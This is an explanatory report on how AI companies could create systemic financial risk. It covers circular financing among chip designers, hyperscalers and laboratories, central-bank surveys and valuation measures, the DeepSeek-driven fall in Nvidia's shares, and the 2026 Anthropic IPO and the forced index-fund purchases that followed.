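# AI firms, financial markets and national security: how to trace the channels of systemic risk

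## What systemic risk is and how AI firms could create it

Systemic risk is the risk that a disturbance stops the financial system from providing services the economy needs, such as payments and credit. A large loss is not systemic by itself, because banks can keep lending and employers can keep paying wages even when investors lose a great deal of money. For example, when US technology shares fell after 2000, investors lost trillions of dollars of paper wealth and a mild recession followed, but there was no banking crisis.

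By 2026 central banks were asking whether a fall in the value of artificial intelligence (AI) firms would end as mildly. Boris Vujčić, vice-president of the European Central Bank (ECB), warned in the foreword to the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) that the share prices of AI-related firms depend on very ambitious earnings expectations and that the firms are adding debt. Public authorities and private companies also rely heavily on a small group of providers, so trouble at one provider could affect them even if they own none of its shares.

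### Shock, vulnerability, channel and amplifier

In its Federal Reserve's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in May, the US central bank calls a financial system stable when lenders and markets can finance households and businesses even after something goes badly wrong. Its staff separate shocks, which are hard to predict, from vulnerabilities, which are existing weaknesses that would make the stress worse and which they can watch as they build. They track four kinds:

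- asset prices that are high relative to fundamentals;
- heavy borrowing by businesses and households;
- leverage, meaning investment with borrowed money, at financial firms;
- funding that investors can withdraw faster than the borrower can sell what it bought.

An analyst needs two more terms to explain how a weakness becomes a crisis. A channel is a route by which a loss or failure in one place causes losses or failures in another. An amplifier is a feature, such as borrowing or forced selling, that makes the shock larger as it spreads.

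The crisis of 2008 had all of these parts. The shock was a fall in US house prices and the resulting mortgage losses. The vulnerability, which predated the shock, was that investment banks such as Lehman Brothers owned about thirty dollars of assets for each dollar of their own capital and financed much of this with loans that lenders could decline to renew the next morning. One channel was money market funds, where companies and households kept cash and which most people had thought of as safe. The Reserve Primary Fund held Lehman debt worth a little over 1% of its assets. Lehman failed on 15 September, and a day later the fund's one-dollar shares were worth 97 cents. Investors pulled about $300 billion out of similar funds that week. The funds stopped buying the short-term debt of ordinary companies, and firms with no connection to mortgages struggled to borrow.

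Leverage amplified the shock by forcing investors to sell. Suppose an investor puts up $10, borrows $90 and buys $100 of bonds. If the bonds fall by 5%, the investor has $95 of bonds, still owes $90, and has $5 left. If the lender insists on the original ten-to-one ratio of bonds to the investor's own money, the investor can hold only $50 of bonds and must sell $45 worth in a market that is already falling. An investor who had bought the same bonds without borrowing would also have lost $5, but would not have had to sell any.

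### The firms and who pays whom

Four kinds of company matter most, and some companies belong to more than one. Google, for example, runs a cloud business, designs chips and owns an AI laboratory.

| Kind of firm | Examples | Who pays it | Whom it pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI laboratory, which develops the most capable models | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind | Users of its models; investors | Hyperscalers for computing; sometimes chip designers |
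| Hyperscaler, which runs very large cloud data centres | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | Cloud customers, AI laboratories among them | Chip designers; data-centre developers; laboratories, as an investor |
| Chip designer | Nvidia, AMD | Hyperscalers, developers and laboratories | Chip factories; laboratories and cloud firms, as an investor |
| Data-centre developer, which builds sites and rents them out | Crusoe, Vantage Data Centers | Hyperscalers and laboratories, as tenants | Builders, power companies and lenders |

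Much of this money goes in a circle. Hiebert (2026) traced it in *AI and financial system interdependencies*, a talk at a conference of the Bank of Finland and the European Systemic Risk Board. Chip makers invest in cloud providers and AI developers, the developers buy cloud services and chips, and the cloud providers order more chips. This is usually called circular financing, in which a supplier funds its own customer, who spends the money on the supplier's products.

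Vujčić wrote that circular financing makes underlying demand hard to gauge. In a hypothetical example, a chip designer invests $10 billion in a laboratory. The laboratory spends $8 billion of it on cloud computing from a hyperscaler, which spends $5 billion of that on the designer's chips. The two suppliers have recorded $13 billion of sales between them, but no outside customer has yet paid for anything. None of this is improper, and the laboratory may well find customers later, but it is impossible to tell from the sales figures alone whether it will.

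The circle can also run in reverse. In Hiebert's version, the chip makers stop investing, the developers stop buying, the cloud providers cut their orders, and data-centre construction shrinks. Builders and utilities lose work they had counted on. This is a painful industrial slump but not yet a systemic one. It can spread to the financial system through lenders. Hiebert showed private credit, meaning loans that funds and other non-banks make directly, supplying 55% of the outside financing that hyperscalers plan for 2025 to 2028. Private credit funds raise their money from banks, insurers, pension funds and, increasingly, retail investors.

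According to *聯儲局調查:87%受訪者列AI為突出金融穩定風險*, a report in the Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞, Federal Reserve staff wrote in their November 2026 assessment that large firms backing smaller data-centre operators might absorb losses in a downturn and so spare the wider financial system. They added that the same firms might be far more exposed than the liabilities on their balance sheets suggest. Both can be true of one company, which could absorb losses up to some point and pass on the rest.

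### The security architecture and the bodies that assess the risk

The security architecture also depends on these companies. The term here means the public bodies, rules and suppliers that defence, cyber protection and critical infrastructure depend on. It includes defence ministries and cyber agencies, the rules on exports, procurement and encryption, and the private firms that supply computing, models and chips. Critical infrastructure includes power grids and payment systems, so the security architecture overlaps with the financial system.

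Unlike a market loss, a failure in the overlap can spread without share prices falling first. The chapter *Near-Term Risks to the Financial System* in the Federal Reserve's May report describes how a cyber event at one financial institution could drain liquidity from markets, shake depositors' confidence and force asset sales. An attack on a critical third party, an outside supplier that many financial firms share, could hit all of them at once, and the damage is greater when they have no substitute.

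Seven bodies publish most of the official assessments, and their powers differ a great deal:

- The Federal Reserve sets capital and liquidity requirements for large US banks, runs stress tests on them and can lend in an emergency.
- The ECB directly supervises the largest banks in the euro area and can raise some of the capital requirements that national authorities set.
- The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) watches the whole EU financial system and issues warnings and recommendations, but it cannot give orders.
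- The Bank of England supervises UK banks and insurers, sets a capital buffer for banks, and can write rules for suppliers that the Treasury designates as critical third parties.
- The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, collects data and hosts the committee that drafts global bank standards. It supervises no banks itself.
- The International Monetary Fund (IMF) examines countries' financial systems and lends to governments, but does not regulate firms.
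- The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates the finance ministries, central banks and regulators of the large economies. Its recommendations have no legal force.

Most of these powers apply only to financial firms. A central bank can make a bank hold more capital against a data-centre loan, but it cannot make an AI laboratory borrow less. The British regime for critical third parties reaches further than most because it can cover a cloud company, but it deals with the continuity of the company's services, not the soundness of its finances.

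### What the Federal Reserve's survey counts

The most widely quoted number on the subject comes from a small survey. Twice a year, staff at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York ask professionals at broker-dealers, banks, investment funds and advisory firms about risks to the US financial system. *AI Poses Biggest Threat To Financial System And Wider Global Economy* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that 87% of respondents named AI in September and October 2026, up from 50% in the spring survey, which the Federal Reserve published in May. A correction in risky assets came next at 52%, followed by higher long-term interest rates at 48%, and cyberattacks and the sustainability of government debt at 43% each.

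These figures are counts of mentions. In the spring round, staff asked which shocks over the next 12 to 18 months, "if realized", would do most harm to the functioning of the system. A respondent who thought an AI crash very unlikely but very damaging would still name it, so the 87% cannot be converted into a probability of crisis. The Federal Reserve also attaches a note saying that the answers do not represent its views.

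The samples are also small. Staff surveyed 23 people in autumn 2025, of whom about seven (30%) named AI, and 20 people in spring 2026, of whom ten did. International Business Times did not give the size of the latest panel, but 23 is the smallest number that fits all five published percentages. If that was the size, 20 people named AI. The rise is still striking among professionals whose job is to notice such things, but it is weak evidence of what people at the hundreds of firms outside the survey think.

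Respondents' answers also change with the news. No respondent named an oil shock in autumn 2025, but 70% did after the Iran conflict broke out. By the following autumn, oil had dropped out of the five most common answers.

The headline "biggest threat" is therefore an overstatement, and respondents seem to have ranked the dangers differently by severity. 樊 (2026), in *美联储重磅报告：AI推高股票估值，数据中心热潮堪比本世纪初互联网*, a summary of the November report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, noted that they saw cyberattacks and government debt as having the gravest potential consequences. The label "AI" also covered several different fears, namely high share prices, AI-driven cyberattacks and complicated AI financing. A single percentage doesn't separate these fears, even though a fall in share prices and an attack on a payment system would reach a bank by quite different routes.

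### Why a list of triggers is not an analysis

Jon Danielsson, an economist at the London School of Economics, objects to this approach. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter of teaching slides on financial stability, Danielsson (2026) begins with the usual worries about AI (cyberattacks, herding, overreliance on models, faster markets and a fall in the prices of debt-financed AI assets), then argues that a list of triggers is not a systemic-risk analysis. In his view, almost anything can start a crisis, and the condition of the financial system determines whether it stays contained.

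The dangerous case is a shock that arrives while the system is already under stress, which Danielsson calls the double coincidence. On a calm day, a cyberattack that delays a bank's payments is a costly operational incident. On 1 October 2008, two weeks after Lehman failed, the same attack would have made the crisis worse, because officials and the banks' own crisis teams were already fully occupied and frightened investors would have taken a missing payment as a sign of insolvency. Danielsson concludes that each time the system absorbs an attack, the authorities become more convinced that attacks of that size are manageable, which is true only in calm conditions.

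Danielsson replaces the list with four vulnerabilities. The first is exposure to a cyberattack at a bad moment. The second is monoculture, in which many institutions rely on the same few models. The third is that private firms can use AI to optimise against rules that human supervisors enforce slowly. The fourth is that banks increasingly let AI manage their cash, and it could pull money out of markets faster than any central bank can respond.

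The investment boom is a separate source of risk, which depends on who holds the debt. If shareholders paid for the data centres, the losses fall mostly on them, unless those losses frighten investors elsewhere. Danielsson applies the same reasoning to bondholders, insurers, hedge funds and pension funds. Losses reach credit and payments only when banks hold the debt, so the systemic concern is bank exposure to opaque AI debt.

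The test is a good place to start, but the 2008 crisis suggests that it should not stop at the banks. The Reserve Primary Fund was not a bank, yet its small loss cut off credit to ordinary companies. The ECB similarly says that euro area banks could suffer from a fall in AI assets through their strong links with non-banks, even if they have no material direct exposure. An analyst who finds AI debt at a hedge fund therefore has to ask whom the fund owes. The argument about size also has a limit, because a large enough fall in AI shares would cause stress even if there was none beforehand.

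The evidence on the financial system's condition in 2026 is mixed. In May the Federal Reserve found that US banks' capital was near historic highs and that the debt of businesses and households, relative to the economy, was at levels last seen in the early 2000s. These differences from 2008 are the best reasons to expect losses on AI to stay with the people who invested in it. But hedge funds' leverage was close to a record in May, with a small number of large funds accounting for much of it, and by November, as 樊 reported, it was the highest since the data began in 2013. The largest life insurers were also highly leveraged. The most worrying path therefore runs from AI assets through a leveraged non-bank to the banks that lend to it.

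To assess AI firms, the analyst therefore starts with the possible shock and measures how much market value depends on profits that nobody has earned yet. The next step is to trace the financial channels, first the stock-market listings that carry AI shares into index funds and pensions, and then the debts, leases and guarantees behind the data centres. The analyst can then work out who loses if AI falls short of expectations and, less obviously, who loses if it succeeds. The operational channels require different evidence. The analyst maps dependence on a few suppliers, tests whether firms with the same models would act alike, and judges what AI's ability to hack systems and break codes means for banks and infrastructure. The analyst then examines how governments and AI firms depend on each other, because a government may be customer, regulator and rescuer at once. Testing shocks that pass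 through several channels together makes sense only after these steps, as does choosing safeguards and checking that they work.

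## Measuring how much market value depends on future AI profits

A share's price depends on the profits investors expect the company to make, and for AI companies most of those profits lie years ahead. An analyst can use share prices to estimate how large investors expect those profits to be, then compare the estimate with what the companies earn today. The gap gives an idea of how far prices could fall if expectations changed, but not when they might fall.

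### Price-earnings ratios, the equity premium and concentration

The most common measure is the forward price-earnings ratio. *Asset Valuations*, a chapter of the Federal Reserve's autumn 2025 stability report, defines it as share prices divided by the earnings expected over the next 12 months. If a share costs $100 and analysts expect the company to earn $4 a share over that period, the ratio is 25. Dividing the expected earnings by the price instead gives an earnings yield of 4%.

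The equity risk premium compares the earnings yield with the return on a safe investment. Federal Reserve staff calculate it by subtracting the yield on ten-year US government bonds, adjusted for inflation, from the earnings yield. If the adjusted bond yield is 2%, the premium in the example is two percentage points. The staff call this "a crude measure" of the extra return investors require for holding shares. It is crude because this year's earnings yield doesn't account for growth. A low premium can mean that investors are careless about risk, or that they expect profits to rise fast.

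Forecasts can be wrong, so some analysts prefer to use profits that companies have already made. *The AI boom* (Andersson, Breckenfelder and colleagues, 2026), a post on the ECB's staff blog, uses the cyclically adjusted price-earnings ratio (CAPE), which the economist Robert Shiller developed. It compares share prices with average inflation-adjusted earnings over the previous ten years. The Bank of England's July 2026 *Financial Stability Report* uses a related measure, the excess CAPE yield, which is the inverse of the CAPE minus the inflation-adjusted bond yield. Like the equity premium, it is low when shares are expensive.

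The last measure is concentration, the share of a stock index that its largest firms, or the firms in one industry, account for.

| Measure | Latest reading | Who and when |
|---|---|---|
| Forward price-earnings ratio, S&P 500 | Lower than a year earlier, above its historical median | Federal Reserve, November 2026, as 樊 summarised it |
| Equity premium, US | Near the low end of its historical range | Federal Reserve, November 2026, as 樊 summarised it |
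| CAPE | US close to its historical peak; euro area up, but considerably lower | Andersson and colleagues, August 2026 |
| Excess CAPE yield, S&P 500 | Falling towards levels last seen in the dot-com bubble | Bank of England, July 2026 |
| AI companies' share of the S&P 500 | About half, up from about a quarter in 2022 | Bank of England, June 2026 data |

The forward ratio has been falling while the CAPE is near a record. They seem to conflict mostly because they divide price by different earnings. Suppose a company earned an average of $2 a share over the past ten years and analysts expect $5 next year. At $100 a share, the price is 50 times past earnings and 20 times expected earnings. Investors who trust the forecast see an ordinary price. If the company then earns only $3, they will have paid 33 times earnings. A falling forward ratio is therefore weak reassurance about AI shares, because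 it falls whenever analysts become more optimistic, and their optimism may be unjustified.

The equity premium has stayed low even as the forward ratio fell because bond yields rose. A drop in the ratio from 25 to 22 raises the earnings yield from 4% to about 4.5%, but if the inflation-adjusted bond yield also rises by half a point, shares are no cheaper relative to bonds than before. US government bond yields rose markedly between the Federal Reserve's May and November reports.

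The concentration figure covers only the S&P 500, which makes up around half of the world's stock-market value, so the AI companies in it account for roughly a quarter of the value of all listed shares. If they fell by 40% and every other share held steady, the S&P 500 would fall by 20%. The figure also depends on a loose definition of "AI company". Bank of England staff built their list from the holdings of AI-themed investment funds and counted each company's whole value. The Bank names Alphabet, Google's parent, among the largest businesses in the AI supply chain, but Alphabet made most of its 2025 revenue from advertising. Staff also used the index's June 2026 membership for every date, so the 2022 figure shows what those members were worth then, which is not quite the index that investors held at the time.

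Shares are also expensive for reasons other than AI. When the Bank's staff removed the 30 S&P 500 stocks that AI affects most, the excess CAPE yield on the rest was still around its lowest since 2007. A general fall in share prices could start outside the AI sector and spread to AI companies.

### Working backwards from the price

A reverse valuation starts from today's price and solves for the profit that would justify it:

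E = V(1 + r)^T / m

V is the company's market value today, r is the yearly return investors require, T is the number of years, and m is the price-earnings ratio at which the shares will trade after T years. E is the annual profit the company must be earning by then.

Suppose an AI laboratory lists its shares at a value of $1.4 trillion. For investors to earn 10% a year, it must be worth $1.4 trillion × 1.1^5, or about $2.25 trillion, after five years. If its shares then trade at 25 times earnings, the laboratory must earn about $90 billion a year. At 15 times earnings, which is closer to the multiple for a mature company, it must earn about $150 billion.

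For comparison, Alphabet earned about $100 billion in 2024 on sales of $350 billion, 26 years after Google's founding. At a profit margin of 25%, our laboratory would need sales of about $360 billion to earn a $90 billion profit. OpenAI's 2025 revenue was about $13 billion, according to press accounts, and it made a loss. The leading laboratories' sales have grown so quickly that a year-old figure is nearly useless, so a fair comparison uses the latest quarter's sales multiplied by four.

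The required profit is proportional to V, so it is easy to update with the current market value. For a 10% annual return over five years, every $100 billion of market value today requires about $6.4 billion of annual profit at the end of that period if the price-to-earnings ratio is then 25, or $10.7 billion if it is 15.

The same calculation looks different for a company that is already very profitable. Nvidia first reached a market value of $5 trillion in October 2025. To justify that value, it would have to earn about $320 billion a year by 2030 if its shares then traded at 25 times earnings, or $540 billion at 15 times. In its financial year to January 2026, it earned about $120 billion on sales of $216 billion. Profit would have to grow by 22% a year for five years in the first case and by 35% in the second. Nvidia's profit had just grown by about 65% in a single year, so 22% is not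 far-fetched. Still, $320 billion is about twice the largest annual profit any listed company had reported by then, Saudi Aramco's $161 billion in 2022.

The formula has no term for dividends. If a company pays out 1% of its value each year, its price needs to rise by only 9% a year to give investors their 10% return, which lowers the laboratory's target from $90 billion to about $86 billion. Dilution raises the target and usually matters more for a young company. Laboratories pay staff in shares and sell new ones to raise money, so each existing share represents a smaller part of the business. If the number of shares grows by 3% a year, the target rises to about $105 billion.

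The calculation also leaves out the chance of failure. If investors think there is an even chance that the laboratory ends up worthless, its earnings in the successful case must reach about $180 billion to give an average return of 10%. Some investors reason this way. Andersson and colleagues partly attribute Nvidia's 20-fold rise since 2022 to "option value": a shareholder can lose no more than the price of the share, while the possible gain is hard to put a limit on. Under this reasoning, a high price is compatible with a large chance of disappointment.

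An analyst then has to ask what the expected profits depend on. The Bank of England points to the speed at which businesses adopt AI, continued access to finance, and the physical build-out, which requires enough memory chips, cooling systems, silicon wafers, lithography machines and electricity. Even a laboratory with plenty of customers might not be able to charge them much. In *Artificial intelligence and Financial Stability*, a speech at the ECB's annual forum in Sintra, Adrian (2026) names competition from open-source models and among the leading laboratories as reasons to worry about profits.

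### The comparison with the dot-com boom

Cisco, which made the equipment that carried internet traffic, is the obvious precedent for Nvidia. Investors were largely right about the internet's growth but paid far too much for Cisco's shares. In March 2000 it was briefly the world's most valuable company, at about $550 billion. By the same formula, with a 10% return and a later ratio of 25, that valuation required annual profits of about $35 billion by 2005. Cisco earned $5.7 billion that year, more than double its profit in 2000, but its shares were about three-quarters below their peak. They did not close above that peak until December 2025.

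At its peak, Cisco was worth around 200 times its annual profit, while Nvidia in October 2025 was worth about 42 times its profit for the financial year then under way. Oninvest's *Fear of lost profits led to inflated valuations of bigtechs* reports that the ECB found a similar difference across the sector. Today's AI companies are highly profitable and diversified, with fast-growing revenue and little debt, according to the ECB, whereas unprofitable start-ups drove the earlier rally.

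The part about debt is now out of date. According to the Bank of England, 2025 was the year AI companies began to need more investment than the cash their businesses generated could cover, and they have borrowed much more since. In 樊's summary of its November report, the Federal Reserve credits strong cash flow with limiting the hyperscalers' need to borrow until this year. It also expects the pace of investment to overtake that of the 1990s telecoms boom soon. Euronews' *ECB draws parallels between AI boom and dotcom bubble* (2026) reported the ECB's warning that a wave of large stock-market listings could be a sign of late-cycle exuberance.

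A building boom makes AI companies' current profits look stronger than they are. Suppose a hyperscaler pays $60 billion for chips that cost the designer $15 billion to make. The designer records a $45 billion profit at once. The hyperscaler spreads the cost over the chips' expected life, say six years, so its own profit falls by only $10 billion in the first year. Together the two companies report $35 billion of extra profit before any user has paid for anything, although the hyperscaler has spent $60 billion in cash. If the chips become obsolete after three years, the yearly charge should have been $20 billion. Circular financing can inflate the figures further, but the effect arises even when every customer pays with its own money. An analyst who compares AI companies with those of 2000 should therefore look at free cash flow, meaning the cash left after investment, as well as earnings.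 The analyst should also separate the companies, because the profits belong mostly to chip designers and hyperscalers, while much of the spending that supports those profits comes from laboratories that lose money.

### The fall in Nvidia's shares after DeepSeek's release

In January 2025 investors changed their minds about AI profits in a single day. On 20 January DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, had released R1, a model that performed close to OpenAI's best public reasoning model and was free to download. DeepSeek had also estimated that the final training run for the model R1 was built on cost less than $6 million. That figure excluded research, failed experiments and buying the chips, but it was still startlingly low. Over the following weekend DeepSeek's app rose to the top of Apple's US download chart.

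On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell by 17%, cutting its market value by almost $600 billion, the largest one-day loss for any company up to then. Investors reasoned that if good models needed fewer chips, Nvidia would sell fewer. They applied the same reasoning to other companies in the supply chain. Broadcom, another chip designer, fell by about 17%, and Vistra, a power company whose shares had risen on hopes of demand from data centres, fell by 28%. Nvidia's current sales had not changed. Under the formula and the same assumptions as before, a loss of $590 billion is equivalent to investors cutting the annual profit they expected in five years' time by about $38 billion.

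The damage was narrow. The S&P 500 lost 1.5%, the Dow Jones index of 30 large companies rose, and no bank or major fund failed. Nvidia regained 9% the next day. Within two weeks, Alphabet and Amazon had announced plans to invest about $75 billion and $100 billion in 2025, more than the year before. Some executives argued that cheaper AI would lead people to use far more of it. The shares did not regain their earlier level until June, partly because US tariffs set off a wider sell-off in April. They then rose well above it, and Nvidia was worth $4 trillion by July.

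The investors who sold had a reasonable argument, because cheaper models reduce the number of chips needed for a given task. Cheaper models also increase the number of tasks worth doing, and in 2025 this second effect on chip demand was larger, though it might not be next time.

A similar shock would now hit a market with more borrowed money in it. The Bank of England found in July 2026 that hedge funds' borrowing from their brokers to hold shares was at a record, up by around 40% in a year, and that their positions had become more concentrated in sectors such as semiconductors. Leveraged exchange-traded funds, which promise retail investors a multiple of each day's price move, had also grown fast. Like any investor who has to keep leverage at a fixed ratio, these funds must sell when prices fall. If a fund promises double the daily move and the shares it holds fall by 10%, it has to sell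 $20 of them that day for every $100 its investors put in. Such funds held only about $200 billion in the United States, compared with about $15 trillion in ordinary exchange-traded funds, but they all have to sell at the same time.

In its November report, the Bank of England said that investors' expectations for AI companies' earnings had swung repeatedly since July. Existing weaknesses amplified some of the market moves, but spillovers between markets were limited.

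### Adrian on whether high valuations are a systemic risk

Tobias Adrian of the IMF addressed this question at Sintra in June 2026, and his answer was roughly "not by themselves". Pressure on S&P 500 valuations had eased from about the 95th percentile of its historical range earlier in the year to nearer the 80th. Prices had adjusted somewhat, but companies had also kept earning more than forecasters expected, particularly those that sell AI chips and frontier models. In Adrian's view, real profits therefore supported the rise in share prices.

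Adrian also argued that the market did not look like a classic bubble, in which prices rise indiscriminately across a sector. In 1999, for example, a company could raise its share price by adding ".com" to its name. But in 2026, shares in some chipmakers soared while shares in parts of the software industry fell sharply, partly because AI might destroy those software companies' business.

This second argument is weaker than it looks. The belief that AI will soon do a great deal of valuable work raises the share prices of chipmakers and lowers those of software firms whose work AI might do. Investors who hold that belief will discriminate between companies whether or not it is correct. The sell-off in software shows that they are considering which companies will gain from AI, but not that they have correctly estimated how much profit it will produce.

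Adrian's main concern was whether the profits would last, because they have to support debt. The largest technology companies finance about half of their AI investment in credit markets, often for longer than the chips and data centres will stay useful. A company can manage that mismatch while customers keep paying, but if earnings disappoint, it still owes money on equipment that has lost its value. According to 信報, Federal Reserve staff share this concern and have warned that an unexpected fall in earnings could lower share prices, tighten credit and reduce investment.

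Andersson and colleagues go further than Adrian and think a correction is likely even if profits hold up and today's prices are rational. They draw on a 2009 model by economists Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi. While only a few companies depend on a technology, investors can protect themselves against its failure by owning shares in many others. Once the whole economy depends on it, its failure would hurt everything they own. Investors then demand a higher return for bearing that risk, and prices fall unless profits grow fast enough to compensate. In the illustration above, suppose the laboratory stays on course to earn $90 billion, but investors come to want a return of 13% a year instead of 10% and expect the shares to trade at 20 times earnings instead of 25. The laboratory's value would drop from $1.4 trillion to about $980 billion, a fall of 30%.

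The mechanism is plausible, but "likely" overstates the evidence for it. Pástor and Veronesi tested their model mainly on two episodes, American railways before the Civil War and the internet, and both are famous because they ended in a crash. Andersson and colleagues accept that prices could rise so far that they would still be above today's level after a correction. Adrian's position is more convincing on the narrower question of systemic risk. A 30% fall in an AI company's shares becomes dangerous when someone has borrowed against them, or against the profits they represent.

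### Why a high ratio does not predict when prices will fall

The most common mistake with all these measures is to use them to predict when prices will fall. On 5 December 1996 Alan Greenspan, then chair of the Federal Reserve, asked whether "irrational exuberance" had inflated share prices. Shares were expensive by the usual ratios, but the Nasdaq index of mostly technology shares almost quadrupled over the next three years and three months. When the market reached its low in October 2002, the S&P 500 was still slightly above its level on the day of the speech. An investor who sold because of Greenspan's remark would have been right about the bubble but gained nothing, even by buying back at the low.

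Official warnings about high valuations are more careful than the headlines. American Banker's *Fed points to market froth as leading stability risk* quotes the Federal Reserve as writing, without saying when, that they "may increase the possibility of outsized drops". The Bank of Canada's *Financial markets* (2026) warns only that stretched prices are more likely to fall sharply if investors lose their appetite for risk or lower their earnings forecasts. Historically, a high CAPE has tended to precede poor returns over the following decade, but it is almost no help in predicting returns over the following year.

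Percentiles are also easy to misread. A valuation at the 95th percentile is higher than 95% of past valuations, but that doesn't mean it has a 95% chance of falling. Market values are also easy to mistake for money. Nvidia's $590 billion was the change in its last traded price multiplied by all its shares, most of which nobody sold that day.

An analyst can avoid these errors by stating the result as a conditional and listing its assumptions. For example, if investors came to expect the laboratory in the illustration to make an annual profit of $60 billion in five years instead of $90 billion, and nothing else changed, its value would fall from $1.4 trillion to about $930 billion.

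## Following a stock-market listing into index funds and pensions

While a company is private, its founders, staff and professional investors bear most of the loss if it fails. A listing passes some of that risk to the public, including people who never chose to invest in the company. This happens because many pension schemes and retirement accounts hold index funds, which buy whatever shares a stock index contains.

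Two listings in 2026 brought AI laboratories to the stock market. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which owns the laboratory xAI, listed on 12 June, and Anthropic listed on 19 November. OpenAI was still private in early December, and Reuters' *Five U.S. state leaders want to delay Anthropic’s index entry* (2026) reported that it may list in 2027.

### From the prospectus to the first trade

A US company that wants to sell shares to the public must first register them with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The registration statement, Form S-1, includes a prospectus that presents the company's accounts, describes its risks and explains who controls it. Companies can submit a draft confidentially, and Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had done so. According to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, companies must then publish the filing at least 15 days before the road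 show, the meetings where they pitch the shares to investors. Anthropic published its filing on 26 October and set a price range 15 days later, on 10 November.

The banks running an initial public offering (IPO) collect orders within that range and then agree a final price with the company. *Your Index Funds Will Soon Be Forced to Buy* (Liverance, 2026) gives Anthropic's opening terms as 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. Seven suppliers, including Nvidia, Google and Microsoft, also agreed to buy $26 billion of non-voting shares at the IPO price. This is another case of circular financing, because these companies sell Anthropic chips and computing.

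Orders were strong enough for Anthropic to charge $83 a share. It raised $81.3 billion, which implies that it sold about 980 million shares. Those initial proceeds were a record, but *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (Inquisitr, 2026) notes that SpaceX's proceeds grew from $75 billion to $85.7 billion after its banks used their option to sell extra shares. Anthropic reserved up to 20% of the shares for retail investors (Revell, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*, 2026), so some savers bought directly.

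Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on their first day of trading and closed at $97.17, according to The Munich Eye's *Anthropic Closes Up 17% on Debut After Record $81.3 Billion IPO*. Within a week they had fallen below $83. By 3 December they had recovered to $121.04. At that price the company was worth $1.58 trillion, according to MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026).

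That figure is about 5% above the $1.5 trillion in reports of the IPO, although the share price had risen by 46%, because the two valuations use different share counts. The IPO figure is "fully diluted", meaning that it includes shares the company may still have to issue, for example to staff. At $83 a share, it implies about 18 billion shares, while MarketWatch's figure implies about 13 billion. On the larger count, Anthropic was worth about $2.2 trillion on 3 December.

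The public could trade only a small part of the company's shares, known as the free float, which was about 5% of the larger share count and 7.5% of the smaller. Most of the rest belonged to insiders who had agreed to a lock-up, a promise not to sell for a set period. *AI: Feeding the Geese Again* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the first large lock-up ends on 15 December, when holders may sell up to 303 million more shares. Other lock-ups end over the following 12 months.

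### How each index admits a newcomer

An index provider sets the rules for which shares belong in an index and how much weight each one gets, and funds that track the index must adjust their holdings to match. Until 2026, most newly listed companies waited months to join an index, but several providers now offer "fast entry", which admits a very large new listing within days or weeks of its first trade.

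| Index | Wait for a very large newcomer | Anthropic's entry |
|---|---|---|
| CRSP US Total Market, which Vanguard's largest fund tracks | Five trading days | After the close on 25 November, by the rule |
| MSCI's global indices | Normally ten trading days | 30 November, after MSCI brought it forward |
| Russell 1000 | About a week in SpaceX's case | Planned for after the close on 11 December |
| Nasdaq-100 | 15 trading days, down from three months | Planned for 21 December |
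| S&P 500 | 12 months, and four profitable quarters | Late 2027 at the earliest |

SpaceX joined the Nasdaq-100 on 7 July, less than a month after listing. Anthropic has to wait slightly longer to join the Nasdaq and Russell indices because it listed so close to their regular December reviews. Business Standard's *Anthropic may take longer than SpaceX to join major stock indexes* (2026) quotes Carsten Hesse of the bank Berenberg, who expected the delay to make the share price "slightly less squeezy".

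The Nasdaq-100 covers 100 of the largest non-financial companies on the Nasdaq exchange, and Nasdaq runs both the exchange and the index. According to Parekh, Nasdaq also dropped the minimum free float when it shortened the wait for entry, and SpaceX reportedly made early entry a condition of choosing Nasdaq over the New York Stock Exchange. S&P Dow Jones Indices kept its 12-month rule, so the S&P 500 funds in which many Americans hold their retirement savings cannot yet buy shares in either company.

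These are mostly US indices, but they also matter for European investors. The ECB noted in 2024 that passive ownership is lower in euro area stock markets than in the US, but that euro area investors are exposed to US passive ownership through their large holdings of US shares.

### Working out the forced purchase

The amount that index funds must buy is

P = A × w

where A is the money tracking the index and w is the newcomer's weight in it. According to Inquisitr's *Anthropic to join Nasdaq-100, with roughly $6 billion in fund buying expected* (2026), products with more than $800 billion track the Nasdaq-100. For the weight, Liverance works through a hypothetical retirement account with $150,000 in a Nasdaq-100 fund, of which $704 would go into Anthropic. That is a weight of 0.47%, and $800 billion × 0.47% is about $3.8 billion.

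That weight is out of date because Liverance calculated it before the final price was known. The 825 million shares then on offer were worth $64 billion at the top of the price range. The 980 million shares Anthropic sold were worth about $119 billion on 3 December, or 1.84 times as much. If nothing else in the index changed, Anthropic's weight would rise to about 0.87% and the forced purchase to $6.9 billion.

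Published estimates vary by a factor of almost three. *Anthropic Joins the Nasdaq-100* (Faisal, 2026) cites $4.6 billion from Bloomberg Intelligence, while Inquisitr gives roughly $6 billion. The most quoted figure, "more than $12 billion", comes from JPMorgan. *Anthropic将于12月纳入纳指100，或吸引127亿美元资金* (金融界, 2026), a report on a Chinese financial site, gives the JPMorgan figure as $12.7 billion.

JPMorgan's estimate implies a weight of about 1.6%. The float may explain part of the difference. If the index provider also counts the 303 million shares that holders can sell from 15 December, the sum above rises to about $9 billion. JPMorgan's analysts may have counted still more shares as tradable, or assumed that more money tracks the index. An analyst who uses the $12 billion figure should attribute it to JPMorgan and say that other estimates are at most half as large.

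The Nasdaq-100 is only one of several indices. Berenberg expected funds tracking all the main ones to buy more than $19 billion of shares in the first month. The research firm Intropic put the purchases at 29% of the shares sold in the IPO. The two estimates are close, since 29% of the 825 million shares then planned, at $78 each, is $18.7 billion.

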